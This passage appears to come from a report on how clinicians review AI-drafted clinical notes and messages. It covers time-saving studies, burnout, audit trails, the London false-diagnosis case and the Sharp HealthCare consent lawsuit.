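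Selective checking works best when a tool fails in predictable ways. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, one scribe repeatedly left out diagnoses. Its users could check for missing diagnoses first, but that habit would not help them catch a different fault introduced by a software update.

The survey was small and was limited to a single hospital. Participants estimated their own checking, and some may have exaggerated it because they knew they were supposed to check. Nearly nine in ten regular users used ChatGPT, so the results may not apply to ambient scribes or to tools inside the EHR.

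### Blind re-review

A health system has to compare signed documents with their sources to find out whether sign-off works as a check. In a blind re-review, an assessor does this for a random sample without knowing who signed each document or whether the signer edited the draft. An assessor who knew this might search harder for errors in unedited documents or be more lenient towards a respected colleague.

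The assessors also need the original drafts, because a signed note without errors could result from good review or from a draft that was already correct. They should look for errors in both versions, using a definition of error that the health system has settled beforehand. The reviewer corrected any error that appears only in the draft, missed any that appears in both versions, and introduced any that appears only in the signed note. Different assessors should read the two versions, because anyone who saw both would know which notes the reviewer had left unedited.

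Zhou and colleagues used much the same approach for dictated notes when they compared successive versions with a fresh transcript. Ambient scribe notes are harder to assess because the recording doesn't contain everything the doctor observed. If a note mentions a swollen ankle but the recording doesn't, an assessor can't immediately tell whether the finding is false. Checking the draft can help. If the doctor added the swelling while editing, they probably saw it. If it was already in the draft and appears in neither the recording nor the earlier record, the software probably invented it.

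Re-review works better for judging a service than an individual doctor. At the rate in the UC Davis ratings, 100 drafts would contain only about five with a serious error, too few to estimate reliably how often one doctor catches them. But a hospital could combine notes from many doctors and compare those signed within a few seconds with those they spent longer on, to see whether a short signing time is a useful warning sign there.

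Some vendors already audit signed notes. Kang and Zhang say that Knowtex regularly checks a sample for factual consistency, but the company keeps the results internal. A hospital that wants an independent audit has to keep or get access to enough recordings and pay people to check the notes against them. It could also plant test errors in drafts, but checking signed notes has the advantage of measuring the errors that the software actually makes.

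Re-reviewing the 143 unedited notes from the UC Davis pilot could have settled which explanation was closer to the truth, if the recordings still existed. If serious errors were as common in these notes as in the rated drafts, about eight of the 143 would contain one. An assessor who recognised every serious error would then have less than a one in 2,000 chance of finding none, and one who recognised only half would have about a 2% chance. Finding none would therefore be strong evidence that the physicians had mostly left the notes unedited because they contained no serious errors.

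## Whether review costs more time than drafting saves

Hospitals adopt drafting tools largely to save clinicians time, but careful checking uses up some of the time saved. If checking and editing a draft takes longer than writing the text from scratch, the clinician must either lose time or sign something they haven't properly checked.

### The account for one message

A drafted reply to a patient is the simplest case. Let w be the time a doctor would take to write the reply from scratch. With the tool, the doctor first spends time r reading the draft. If they use it, they spend time k checking it against the chart and time e editing it. If they don't, they write the reply from scratch after all. When the doctor uses a share u of the drafts, the average saving per message is:

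net saving = u(w − k − e) − r

Suppose a doctor takes 120 seconds to write a message, or 15 seconds to read a draft and another 60 to check and edit it. Checking and editing a draft takes 60 seconds less than writing, but the doctor has to read every draft, including those they discard. The tool saves time only if the doctor uses more than 25% of the drafts (15 ÷ 60). At 20% use, it adds an average of three seconds per message.

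The result depends heavily on how carefully the doctor checks. If a more thorough check adds 30 seconds, the doctor has to use more than half of the drafts to save any time. If checking took 30 of the original 60 seconds and the doctor stops doing it, the three-second loss at 20% use becomes a three-second gain. A measured time saving could therefore mean that the tool works well or that clinicians have stopped checking.

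The formula uses the same w and r for every message. But doctors may use drafts mostly for routine questions, which they could have answered quickly anyway, so w may be shorter for those messages. They may also recognise a useless draft within a couple of seconds, which would make r shorter for the drafts they discard.

### Measured time on messages

In the Stanford pilot by Garcia and colleagues (2024), clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts. Hu and colleagues report that the time clinicians spent reading messages, writing replies and acting on them did not change. This fits the illustration but doesn't confirm its invented times, because many other combinations of times would also produce a difference too small to detect.

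A trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues found more clearly that drafts added time. The researchers gave 52 primary care physicians access to drafts in two waves, compared them with 70 others, and examined 10,679 replies. Physicians with access spent significantly longer reading and no less time replying, and their replies were significantly longer. They often kept a draft's pleasantries but rewrote its substance.

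Light editing was also rare in the pilot by Afshar and colleagues, where clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with minimal changes or none. All three studies used GPT-4, so they are better evidence about the first generation of these tools than about current ones. With a better model, clinicians would probably use more of the drafts and edit them less. They would still need to read each draft and check the ones they intend to send.

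### How much of a draft a doctor would rewrite

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a study from Dartmouth in the US, tested more recent models but did not measure time. The researchers trained models on about 144,000 of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a large rural health system, and tested the drafts on three sets with a total of 700 messages.

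The researchers inferred how much editing an AI draft would need by comparing it with a clinician's reply. They split the reply into sentences and used a language model to look for matching content in the draft. Content found only in the reply counted as text the clinician would have to add, and content found only in the draft counted as text to delete. They combined these measures into a score from 0 to 1 that estimated the share of editing work the draft would save, assuming that adding and deleting text take equal effort.

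Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.26, with a prompt that described what clinicians' replies usually contain. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this score as a reduction of about 26% in editing. A small model that they trained scored 0.25.

Clinicians answer the same message in different ways, so these low scores don't necessarily mean the drafts were wrong. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was only 0.24. A doctor given a sensible draft would probably accept some wording they would not have chosen, so the method may overestimate how much they would edit. It may also be a poor guide to time, since deleting a paragraph is much faster than writing one.

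A rough calculation suggests that reading a Gemini draft takes nearly as long as typing the words it supplies. The drafts contained 43% of the content of the clinicians' replies, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched those replies. For a 70-word reply, the average in that test set, a draft of about 150 words would supply about 30. The doctor would delete the other 120 and write 40 more. Having 30 words ready saves 45 seconds for a doctor who types 40 words a minute. Reading the draft at 240 words a minute takes about 38 seconds, which leaves about seven for deleting the surplus and checking the rest.

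The extra text also tends to need checking. Drafts from models without any adaptation included a medical assessment 89% of the time and a treatment plan 82% of the time, compared with 34% and 19% for clinicians' replies. Only 2% of those drafts included questions about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. A reviewer therefore has more medical claims to verify and may still need to add an important question about symptoms.

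In an example from Dartmouth's news release *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI suggested telling her that the medication might require changes to her diet, while a physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

The release makes two claims that go beyond the paper. It says the portal already uses AI to draft replies, but according to the paper, the hospital network is not an early adopter and the researchers could not use their models on live messages. The release also says physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would spend writing replies themselves. That is possible, but the release itself leaves measuring editing time to future work.

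Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, told Dartmouth that physicians he works with say drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guessed that drafts would help substantially only once doctors had to edit less than 30% of the content. If the best models in the study remove only about a quarter of the editing, they are far from that threshold.

### Visit notes

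A doctor who uses an ambient scribe usually starts from its draft, so u is close to 1 for the visits they record. The scribe then saves time only if reading, checking and editing the draft take less time than writing the note.

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *JAMA*, April 2026) is the largest study. It covered 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems between June 2023 and August 2025, of whom 1,809 received access to a scribe. The researchers compared the change in these adopters' EHR time with the change among their colleagues over the same period.

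| Outcome | Change with a scribe, relative to colleagues | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, per eight hours of scheduled patient time | 16.0 minutes less | 13.7 to 18.3 less |
| All EHR work, per eight hours | 13.4 minutes less | 9.1 to 17.7 less |
| EHR work outside scheduled hours, per eight hours | 3.1 minutes less | 6.8 less to 0.5 more |
| Visits per week | 0.49 more | 0.17 to 0.81 more |

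AI drafting saves about 10% of documentation time, which is one minute per visit if a doctor has 16 half-hour visits in eight hours. Reading a 240-word note from beginning to end could take that long, so the average saving would disappear if clinicians carefully read each draft one more time than they do now.

Documentation time fell by 26.9 minutes in primary care but only 7.0 minutes in the surgical specialties. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that only 32% of users used it that often. That percentage includes 452 adopters whose level of use was unknown, counted as infrequent users. Excluding them, the share is 43%.

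Clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to have a scribe, so the adopters may have been those who expected to gain the most from one. Frequent users may use the scribe often because it suits their work, and the remaining clinicians might not save 27 minutes by using it more. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* points out that clinicians at these academic sites see far fewer patients per week than many others do. A busy family practice could save more in total, though it would also have more drafts to check.

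*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) is a randomised trial that avoids self-selection by assigning 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to one of two commercial scribes or to their usual way of working. Rotenstein and colleagues report that one product cut documentation time by 9.5% and the other did not reduce it. The 9.5% saving is close to the 10% from the five health systems, which makes it less likely that self-selection explains all of the 10%. The second product's result suggests that hospitals should not expect the same benefit from every scribe. UCLA Health acknowledges in *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* that the trial took place at one academic centre over a fairly short period.

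Neither study measured how long clinicians spent checking drafts. The best available figure comes from O'Kane and colleagues, who report that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, a clinician with 16 visits in a day would spend 72 minutes editing.

Before adopting a scribe, clinicians in the five health systems spent about 2.7 hours on documentation per eight scheduled hours, or ten minutes per half-hour visit. If a scribe had replaced those ten minutes with 4.5 minutes of editing, they would have saved about 88 minutes a day. Even the frequent users saved less than a third of that. Some of them used the scribe in only half of their visits, and some of the ten minutes probably covers work that a scribe doesn't do. Clinicians may also take longer to edit a real note than a simulated one.

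The EHR logs behind these results may also miss any reading that doctors do in the scribe's own app. The time savings in the logs also depend on how carefully clinicians reviewed the drafts, which nobody measured.

### Summaries of hospital stays

Grolleau and colleagues tested their own tool, MedAgentBrief, at a 24-bed unit run by Stanford Health Care. Over ten weeks from August 2025, 11 hospital physicians received an email each morning with an AI-drafted hospital course summary for each of their patients. They could use, edit or ignore each draft.

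The physicians used AI content in 219 of 384 discharges (57%). The tool wrote a new draft for each patient every night, so it generated 1,274 drafts in all, more than three per discharge. Physicians who read every emailed draft, rather than only the last, would have spent time reading several drafts for one summary, though they may have found the daily drafts useful as updates on the patient.

The physicians believed they saved more than ten minutes per summary, but the EHR logs showed a saving of three minutes at best, according to Stanford. Only seven physicians had earlier data for comparison. Median time per summary fell by up to 2.9 minutes for five of them and rose by up to 1.5 minutes for the other two. Even the largest reduction, from 10.7 minutes to 7.8, could have been due to chance.

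That physician could hardly have saved more than ten minutes on a task that took 10.7 minutes. But the log counted only time spent in the discharge summary. April Liang, one of the researchers, estimated that she needs 15 to 30 minutes to write a summary, and some of that time presumably goes to reading older notes elsewhere in the EHR. If a draft spared her some of that reading, the log did not count the time she saved. The log also left out the time physicians spent reading the drafts in their email, so the true saving could be larger or smaller than the logged one.

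### Measured time and felt workload

The physicians at Stanford saved little time, but their average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. A separate measure of the mental demands of the work fell from 57.5 to 52.3 out of 100, but this change could easily have been due to chance. In the two studies of messages, clinicians' impressions also did not match the measured time.

| Study | Measured time | What clinicians reported |
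|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues, messages | No change in reading, writing or reply time | Lower task load and less work exhaustion |
| Tai-Seale and colleagues, messages | Longer reading time, no change in reply time | Mixed views, from helpful to ineffective |
| Grolleau and colleagues, hospital course summaries | At most 2.9 minutes less per summary | Lower burnout, and a belief that they saved over ten minutes |

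The researchers told Stanford that revising a draft probably feels like less effort than writing a summary from scratch. Some clinicians also distinguish between saving effort and saving time. Hu and colleagues describe a project by Yan and colleagues in which 72% of the clinicians surveyed thought drafted messages could reduce their mental load, while only 41% thought the drafts could reduce the time they spent on their inbox.

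Other studies of scribes also found less burnout. In the largest survey across several sites that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, the share of clinicians who met the criteria for burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4%. One study found no significant change. Rebecca Mishuris, the *JAMA* study's senior author, told Mass General Brigham that the modest time savings were unlikely to fully explain the reductions in burnout.

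Most of this evidence comes from surveys before and after clinicians received a scribe. Burnout can fall for other reasons over the same months, and clinicians who disliked the tool may not have answered the second survey. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes stronger evidence from a randomised trial. The trial assigned 66 clinicians to three groups that started using a scribe at different times, and burnout scores fell by a clinically meaningful amount. The clinicians knew when they had the scribe, so their expectations could have influenced their answers.

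This relief is valuable even if AI drafting saves no time, because a doctor's job is better when they can look at the patient instead of the keyboard, or no longer dread starting notes from a blank page in the evening. But reviewing drafts less carefully would also make the work feel lighter. None of these studies compared the fall in burnout with how thoroughly the same clinicians checked their drafts, so the results can't show how much of the relief would remain if everyone checked every draft properly.

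### Work that moves to other people

All of these studies counted the time of the clinicians who used the tool. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, argue that an AI scribe also moves work to other people and to later stages of care. Their article is a commentary that gives reasons to expect this effect but doesn't measure it.

One of their examples is a draft in which a tentative discussion becomes a definite plan. Suppose a doctor says a scan might be worth considering if the cough persists, but then signs a note that lists the scan as planned. The doctor hasn't ordered one, so the note conflicts with the order list. The nurse or receptionist who arranges follow-up wasn't in the room and has to ask the doctor, call the patient or guess.

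Such queries could use up much of the time that drafting saves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scribe saves the doctor one minute per note, but one note in 20 leads to an extra query that takes a nurse or coder five minutes and the doctor three. The queries then take an average of 24 seconds per note, or 40% of the time saved. A study of the doctor's documentation time would not include the time spent by the nurse or coder. The calculation should count only queries that would not have occurred if the doctor had written the note.

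Patients can also end up doing some of the review work. In Healthwatch England's account, the patient who found a wrong diagnosis had to report it and wait for staff to correct it. This may take hours of a patient's time, which hospital logs don't record.

AI-drafted replies to messages could save nurses time or add to their work. Hu and colleagues report that more than 90% of the nurses in the pilot by English and colleagues believed the drafts improved efficiency, but there were only 12 nurses. If good drafts let nurses answer more messages themselves, doctors will have fewer messages to handle, but nurses will have more drafts to check. A study that measured only doctors' time would show this as a saving.

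Work can also move to later in the day. Preston and colleagues point out that a doctor can't check the draft during the consultation, because the scribe hasn't written it yet. The longer the doctor waits to check the draft, the more effort it takes to recall the visit.

Clinicians may have used some of the time that a scribe saves to think through the case. Preston and colleagues note that clinicians partly work out a diagnosis and plan by writing them down, and that trainees practise clinical reasoning in this way. For example, a doctor might realise while typing that two symptoms don't fit the diagnosis. If a doctor reading a finished draft doesn't notice the mismatch, a time study would record the time saved but not the missed observation.

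### Longer notes and their later readers

O'Kane and colleagues report that several studies that found less time spent on notes also found that the notes became longer and that clinicians typed a smaller share of the text. A longer note may be a minor nuisance for one reader, but a note can have many readers, and each spends extra time reading it.

If a note grows by 100 words, a reader at 240 words a minute needs 25 more seconds. Three readers would need 75 more seconds in total, which is longer than the minute the doctor saved by not writing it. In practice, busy readers will skim a longer note and may miss the sentence they needed.

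The extra text can be useful, though. O'Kane and colleagues cite a nursing study in which 50.5% of the patient problems that staff discussed aloud never reached the record. A longer note that includes such a problem could save a later reader a phone call or a repeated question. Whether longer notes take more time overall depends on what the added sentences contain, which the studies of note length don't show.

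Some later readers will be AI systems that draft the next document. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, simulated this with the records of 300 hospital admissions from before the era of language models. They inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes into each record, then had other models write the hospital course summary from the enlarged record. In the most extreme version, the inserted text made up half the record.

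The AI summaries inserted into the records made later summaries slightly worse. When the researchers inserted the most AI text, another model rated the later summaries' accuracy about half a point lower on a five-point scale than when they inserted the same length of copied human text. That difference is only about half the variation between repeated runs on one record, but all seven models that read the records scored lower on a measure of similarity to the clinicians' own summaries.

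The problem apparently came from what the AI summaries included and left out. Length alone did not cause it, because equally long passages of copied text or standard filler had little effect. AI wording did not cause it either, since the results barely changed when a model rephrased copied human notes without altering their content. A hospital that limited only the length of its notes might therefore not prevent the problem.

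In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues added a diagnosis to a note and described it as still under consideration. The main model repeated the diagnosis in 24.6% of the later summaries when it commonly occurs with the patient's main condition, and in 16.1% when it does not. The summaries that repeated it nearly always described it as possible, as the note had. The usual automated quality scores did not detect the change.

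A clinician who reviewed 24 of these cases judged only 14 of the added diagnoses truly unsupported by the record. Seven of the 14 reappeared in the later summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or changes in treatment. The time lost to one unchecked phrase could then include an appointment, a scan and a doctor's explanation that the patient never had the condition.

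These experiments used artificial insertions, and nobody reviewed the summaries before the next model read them. In a hospital, a clinician could remove the unsupported diagnosis at each sign-off, but tracing it to its origin could take much longer than reading the summary.

### How saved minutes become extra visits

Clinicians don't necessarily keep the time that a scribe saves. A manager may add an appointment to the schedule, or a doctor who is running on time may agree to see one more patient. In the five health systems, adopters had 0.49 more visits per week relative to their colleagues. Visits fell in both groups over the period, but by less among the adopters.

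An extra half visit per week could absorb most of the time saved. It is an increase of about 1.7%, or about eight minutes of appointments per eight hours of scheduled patient time. The adopters also did about three and a half hours of EHR work outside scheduled time for every eight scheduled hours, so the extra visits would add nearly four minutes of that work. The total is about 12 minutes, close to the 13.4 minutes of EHR time that the scribe saved.

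This estimate is rough. Given the confidence interval for the number of extra visits, the time they took could be anywhere from about four to 20 minutes, and they would take away less time if they filled schedule gaps that the clinician could not otherwise have used. Still, the extra visits are one possible reason why work outside scheduled hours hardly changed. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest another reason, that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other tasks, such as answering messages or reviewing documentation for accuracy.

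More visits benefit the patients who get earlier appointments. They also bring in a little more revenue, which Rotenstein and colleagues estimate at $167 per month for each clinician with a scribe. A health system that wants a larger return has a reason to ask clinicians for more visits than they have added so far.

Grolleau and colleagues warn that the benefits of their tool could disappear if hospitals respond by pressing clinicians to see more patients, epocrates reports. The same pressure could weaken review. Preston and colleagues argue that the promise of saved time can itself lead people to expect clinicians to check quickly. If a clinic schedules appointments assuming each note takes one minute less, a doctor who spends that minute checking the draft will fall behind. Each added visit also brings another draft to check.

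## What the signature records and what it leaves out

Suppose a patient disputes a sentence in a signed note a year after the visit. The signature shows who approved the note and when. To trace where the sentence came from, an investigator would also need the original draft, the reviewer's changes, the software version and the recording. Knowing what was on the reviewer's screen at signing would help the investigator judge whether the reviewer could have caught the error.

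### What an audit trail keeps

An *audit trail* is the stored history of who generated, viewed, changed and signed a document, and when. In an EHR it usually has two parts. An access log records the user, patient, action and time whenever someone opens, edits, prints or signs part of a record. A version history stores the text, typically at signing and at each later amendment. An investigator can learn from the log that a doctor edited a note at 10:22, but only the stored versions show that the doctor changed a dose.

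This works well for text that a clinician types into the EHR, but an AI draft may be edited before it gets there. If a doctor edits the draft in the AI scribe's window and pastes in the result, the first version in the EHR is the edited text, under the doctor's name.

| Evidence | Where it is likely to be | How an investigator can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed text and later amendments | The EHR | Rarely lost, because they are part of the patient's record |
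| Original draft | The vendor's system, or the EHR if the scribe runs inside it | The vendor deletes it, or the doctor's edits overwrite it |
| Reviewer's changes | Found by comparing the draft with the signed text | The draft is gone |
| Software version | The vendor's release history | Nothing in the note links it to a release |
| Recording and transcript | Usually the vendor's system | The vendor deletes them on schedule |
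| Screen at signing | Partly in the access log | The log lists the documents the reviewer opened, but not what they scrolled to or read |

Knowtex compared drafts with signed notes for more than a million visits, so at least some vendors keep drafts for a time. But in the UC Davis pilot, the vendor had editing figures for only 960 of 7,545 notes (13%) because of technical problems. If a vendor can't match most drafts to signed notes during a study, a hospital shouldn't assume the vendor could do so for one disputed note a year later.

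A single version number also doesn't fully describe the software. In their 2026 paper on choosing ambient scribes, Biro and colleagues explain that vendors update the underlying model, its settings and the instructions they give it. A scribe can therefore start to write different notes under the same name. Even researchers can lack this information. The audit by Fox and colleagues has no version identifiers for the products they tested. An investigator cannot recover a lost draft by running the recording through the software again, because a language model can produce different text from the same input.

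Biro and colleagues also state that there are "no established standards for audit trails of clinical note generation today". They cite no source for this, and their paper is an expert viewpoint, not a systematic search for standards. Taken literally, though, the claim is narrow and plausible, because the logging rules that do exist are general. In the US, the HIPAA Security Rule, part of federal health privacy law, requires health systems to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information, but it dates from 2003 and doesn't specify what to keep about an AI draft.

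Two other sources are consistent with the claim but don't prove it. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* advises businesses to check whether their contracts with AI vendors require tamper-proof logs of who accessed or deleted a recording. Businesses would have less need to negotiate for these logs if a common standard already required them. Castro (2026), in *AI in clinical documentation*, argues that "clicking 'sign' is not the same as authorship" and wants hospitals to adopt audit trails that demonstrate "meaningful engagement" by the clinician.

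Castro, a physician, is asking for more than a log can provide, since no log can prove that a doctor was paying attention.

### The London screening case

A London case from 2025 shows why saved versions matter. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-twenties who received an invitation to diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through his medical history with him.

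He then requested his full records and traced the diabetes diagnosis to a summary labelled "generated by Annie AI". Annie, made by Anima Health, suggests summaries and codes for documents arriving at a GP practice. The summary had appeared around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, which it did not mention. It listed chest pain, shortness of breath, likely angina and type 2 diabetes, along with doses of drugs he wasn't taking. It gave the sender's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City".

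Matthew Noble, a doctor representing the NHS, told Nolan that this was a one-off human error. He said a medical summariser, who condenses incoming documents for the record, had spotted the mistake and was working on a corrected version, but was then distracted and "inadvertently saved the original version".

The false entries are well documented, because Nolan reviewed the patient's records. The explanation for them comes only from Noble, and Anima did not respond to Nolan's questions about the incident.

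If Noble is right, the summariser noticed the error and it entered the record anyway. Reading more carefully would not have prevented this, but a final check of the text being saved might have. The patient's record would look the same if the summariser had saved the draft without reading it. An audit trail could show which happened if it stored unsaved edits, or at least logged that someone had been editing. If it kept only saved versions, there may be no trace of the corrected text.

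The strange address, "Health Hospital" in "Health City", looks like sample text. The software may have processed a test document, or it may have received an unreadable letter and made up the contents, but these are guesses. Finding out would require both the document the software received and the summary it wrote. The answer matters for other patients because a test document could be an isolated mix-up, while a model that makes up diagnoses when it can't read a letter could do so again at any practice that uses it.

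The label helped the patient find the source of the diagnosis, but it could not show where the false information had gone since. Nolan presumes that the screening invitation came from the summary, so the practice had to correct the summary and find any other service that had acted on it.

### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

In a California lawsuit, a patient disputes a sentence about consent in his notes, which the signing clinician could have checked without opening any other record. de Marco (2025), in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, reports that Sharp, a San Diego health system, began using the ambient scribe Abridge in April 2025. The patient, Jose Saucedo, alleges that a Sharp clinic recorded his appointment that July without telling him, and that he found out only when he read his notes. There he read that he had been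 "advised" of the recording and had "consented", both of which he alleges are false.

Saucedo filed the suit as a proposed class action on 26 November 2025. In the complaint, he estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. In California, everyone in a confidential conversation has to consent before anyone records it.

These are all allegations, and Sharp told reporters it could not comment on the litigation. According to the complaint, the clinic apologised to Saucedo and acknowledged the recording, but this doesn't establish whether anyone had asked for his consent. The case was still open in spring 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, by the lawyers Farley and Saladrigas (2026), listed it that May among cases for companies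 to follow. Neither source describes a ruling on whether the statements in the notes were false. Farley and Saladrigas also mention a second California suit, *Stewart v. Kurien*, that makes the same allegation about consent.

It is also unclear who put the sentence in the notes. In de Marco's account of the complaint, Abridge inserted it automatically. Medscape Medical News' *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent* quotes a passage that blames the defendants (Sharp and its affiliated medical groups) for using "boilerplate language" when they knew they had no reliable process for obtaining consent. Both accounts could be true if the software inserted wording that Sharp had chosen. An audit trail that marked standard text could show who wrote it, when someone switched it on, and whether the clinician confirmed it for that visit.

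A false consent statement should be among the easiest errors to catch, because the clinician doesn't need a transcript to know whether they asked the patient just before the visit. But a clinician who sees the same sentence in every note may soon stop reading it. If Saucedo's allegations are true, the clinician signed a false statement about their own conduct, perhaps without considering it.

Automatic text is poor evidence even when it is true. If software adds "the patient consented" to every note, nobody can use the sentence to tell which patients agreed. A hospital that relied on it would have no evidence of consent for any individual visit, even if most of its clinicians had asked for it.

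Fisher Phillips recommends switching off such default text, requiring someone to confirm consent by hand, and storing the confirmation separately from the note. These steps would matter more where the law requires disclosure. In Louisiana, for example, clinicians have to tell patients aloud before recording, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*. But a clinician could still tick a box out of habit.

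UC San Diego Health told Sisson, for *Does AI belong in the exam room?*, that it obtains written consent from patients every year and spoken consent from everyone in the room at each visit. This arrangement is stronger because the written form is evidence that doesn't depend on the note, though it can't prove that a clinician asked again on a particular day.

### Keeping or deleting the recording

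Saucedo asked Sharp and Abridge to delete the recording and any transcripts. According to the complaint as reported by Medscape Medical News, Sharp staff told him that the vendor kept the data for 30 days after a visit and could not delete it promptly. Sharp instead offered to remove or modify the note.

Either step could have destroyed evidence for his case. The recording might have helped to show whether anyone told him he was being recorded. The note contained the statement he was complaining about, and changing the note would have hidden that statement from later readers unless the EHR kept the earlier version. Saucedo is also asking for his records to be amended, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. A clinic can amend records without losing evidence by adding a dated correction and keeping the original text in the version history.

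Even a complete recording might not settle a dispute about whether the patient agreed to be recorded. Abridge suggests that clinicians tell patients, "I will be using a tool that records our conversation", and ask whether that is okay. A clinician who follows this advice asks before starting the recording, so the patient's answer isn't on it. The clinician would have to ask again once the recording has started to capture the answer.

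For errors about the visit itself, a recording is much better evidence, but only if it still exists when someone notices the error. If patients and colleagues noticed errors at a steady rate over the year after a visit, a recording kept for 30 days would be available for only about 8% of those errors (30 ÷ 365). They may notice more errors in the first weeks, when patients read their notes and remember the visit, but they may not notice an error such as a wrong medication until the next appointment.

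Keeping every recording for a year would solve that problem but create others. Leaked recordings would reveal far more than a leaked note, and the vendor might use the recordings for its own purposes. The National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room* describes a proposed class action against Allegheny Health Network, in Pennsylvania, alleging that patients were not told Abridge could keep their conversations for commercial purposes. The same publication's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI* describes a November 2026 suit against Dayton Children's Hospital, in which a mother alleges that a vendor kept recordings or transcripts and used data from the visits to improve its commercial models. Neither article reports a finding that the allegations are true. A hospital that wants recordings as evidence can reduce the risk of vendor misuse with a contract that prohibits any other use.

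Longer retention might not help patients who can't get the recording. A Washington judge held that patients have no right to exam-room audio because it serves administrative purposes and is like handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. Where that reasoning applies, patients would have to rely on memory when a sentence is disputed, even though the hospital could replay the conversation to check it.

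Clinicians may not know what recordings exist either. In the Los Angeles Times' *Your mental health provider might be secretly tracking sessions with AI* (2026), clinicians at the US health system Kaiser Permanente say that its consent process doesn't explain where it stores recordings, how long it keeps them, or who can access them, and that they could not find out when they asked. One of them, Ilana Marcucci-Morris, sits on a union bargaining committee and chose not to use the AI scribe, so she isn't neutral. Still, a therapist without this information can't tell a patient whether a recording of last month's session still exists.

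As a compromise, a hospital could keep the draft and the reviewer's changes for as long as the signed note, and delete the recording after a short fixed period unless someone disputes the note. The draft is usually less sensitive than the recording, though it may contain something the reviewer deleted for privacy. An investigator can use the draft to tell whether the software or the clinician introduced an error, but not to establish what the patient said. The hospital would also need a log of deletions, so that an investigator who finds no recording can tell whether the vendor deleted it on schedule or after a complaint.

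### A minimal sign-off record

The table is an invented sign-off record for the opening case, in which the doctor corrects the spelling of ramipril, a blood-pressure tablet, but misses that the patient has stopped taking it.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | 2 March, 10:00, in person | Could the doctor have examined the patient? |
| Source material | Ten-minute recording without pauses; medication list from the EHR | What information did the software have? |
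| Software | Product name, release 4.2, note template 7 | Which other notes might have the same fault? |
| Original draft | 200 words, including "ramiprill 5 mg daily" | What did the software write? |
| Changes before sign-off | "ramiprill" changed to "ramipril" | What did the reviewer correct, and did they introduce an error? |
| Reviewer and signer | Dr Patel, who saw the patient | Who checked the draft, and what did they know first-hand? |
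| Review | Opened 10:12:10, signed 10:12:50; transcript not opened | Was there time to read the draft, and what did the reviewer consult? |
| Consent | Patient agreed aloud; Dr Patel entered this by hand at 10:00 | Who confirmed that the patient agreed? |
| Retention | Recording deleted on schedule on 1 April; draft kept with the note | What evidence remains, and why is the rest missing? |
| Later corrections | 20 April: patient reports having stopped ramipril before the visit | How long was the error in the record, and who found it? |

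The EHR and the scribe could fill in most of these fields automatically, and everything except the recording is short text. The source material field should list any pauses in the recording, because some doctors stop it when a patient asks. A fact from those minutes could be correct in the note but absent from the recording.

From this record, the practice can tell that the error was already in the draft, so Dr Patel did not introduce it. Dr Patel changed a word in the line containing the error, and so must have looked at that line. The note was open for 40 seconds. Reading its 200 words at 240 words a minute would take 50 seconds, so Dr Patel probably skimmed at least part of it. The error went uncorrected for 49 days, and the practice can use the access log to identify anyone who opened the note during that time and may have relied on the error.

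Doctors may reasonably object to the review field. A manager could use it to rank them by speed, and a lawyer could present a 40-second review as proof of carelessness, even though a doctor who has just seen the patient can check a short note quickly. If doctors expect this, some will leave notes open while they do something else, and the recorded times will become useless. A practice could limit the problem by using the field only to investigate errors and to study groups of notes.

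The record also doesn't show what caused the error. The software may have copied ramipril from an out-of-date medication list, misheard the patient, or left out what the patient said about stopping. The practice could look for the same error in other notes from release 4.2, but it can't check this conversation, because the vendor deleted the recording 19 days before the patient wrote in. If Dr Patel sincerely remembers the patient saying that they still took the tablet, the practice has only two conflicting accounts of what was said.

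## What reviewers know about the tool they are checking

Even a complete sign-off record would not show what Dr Patel understood when signing the note. A reviewer can know whether the text is true of the patient, where the tool tends to fail, or what a signature commits them to, without knowing the other two.

A family doctor who has treated the same patient for 20 years may be using an AI scribe for the first time. She will probably notice if the draft lists a drug the patient has never taken. But she doesn't know that this product often leaves out the diagnosis, so she doesn't check whether it's there, and she thinks of signing as a way to close the visit.

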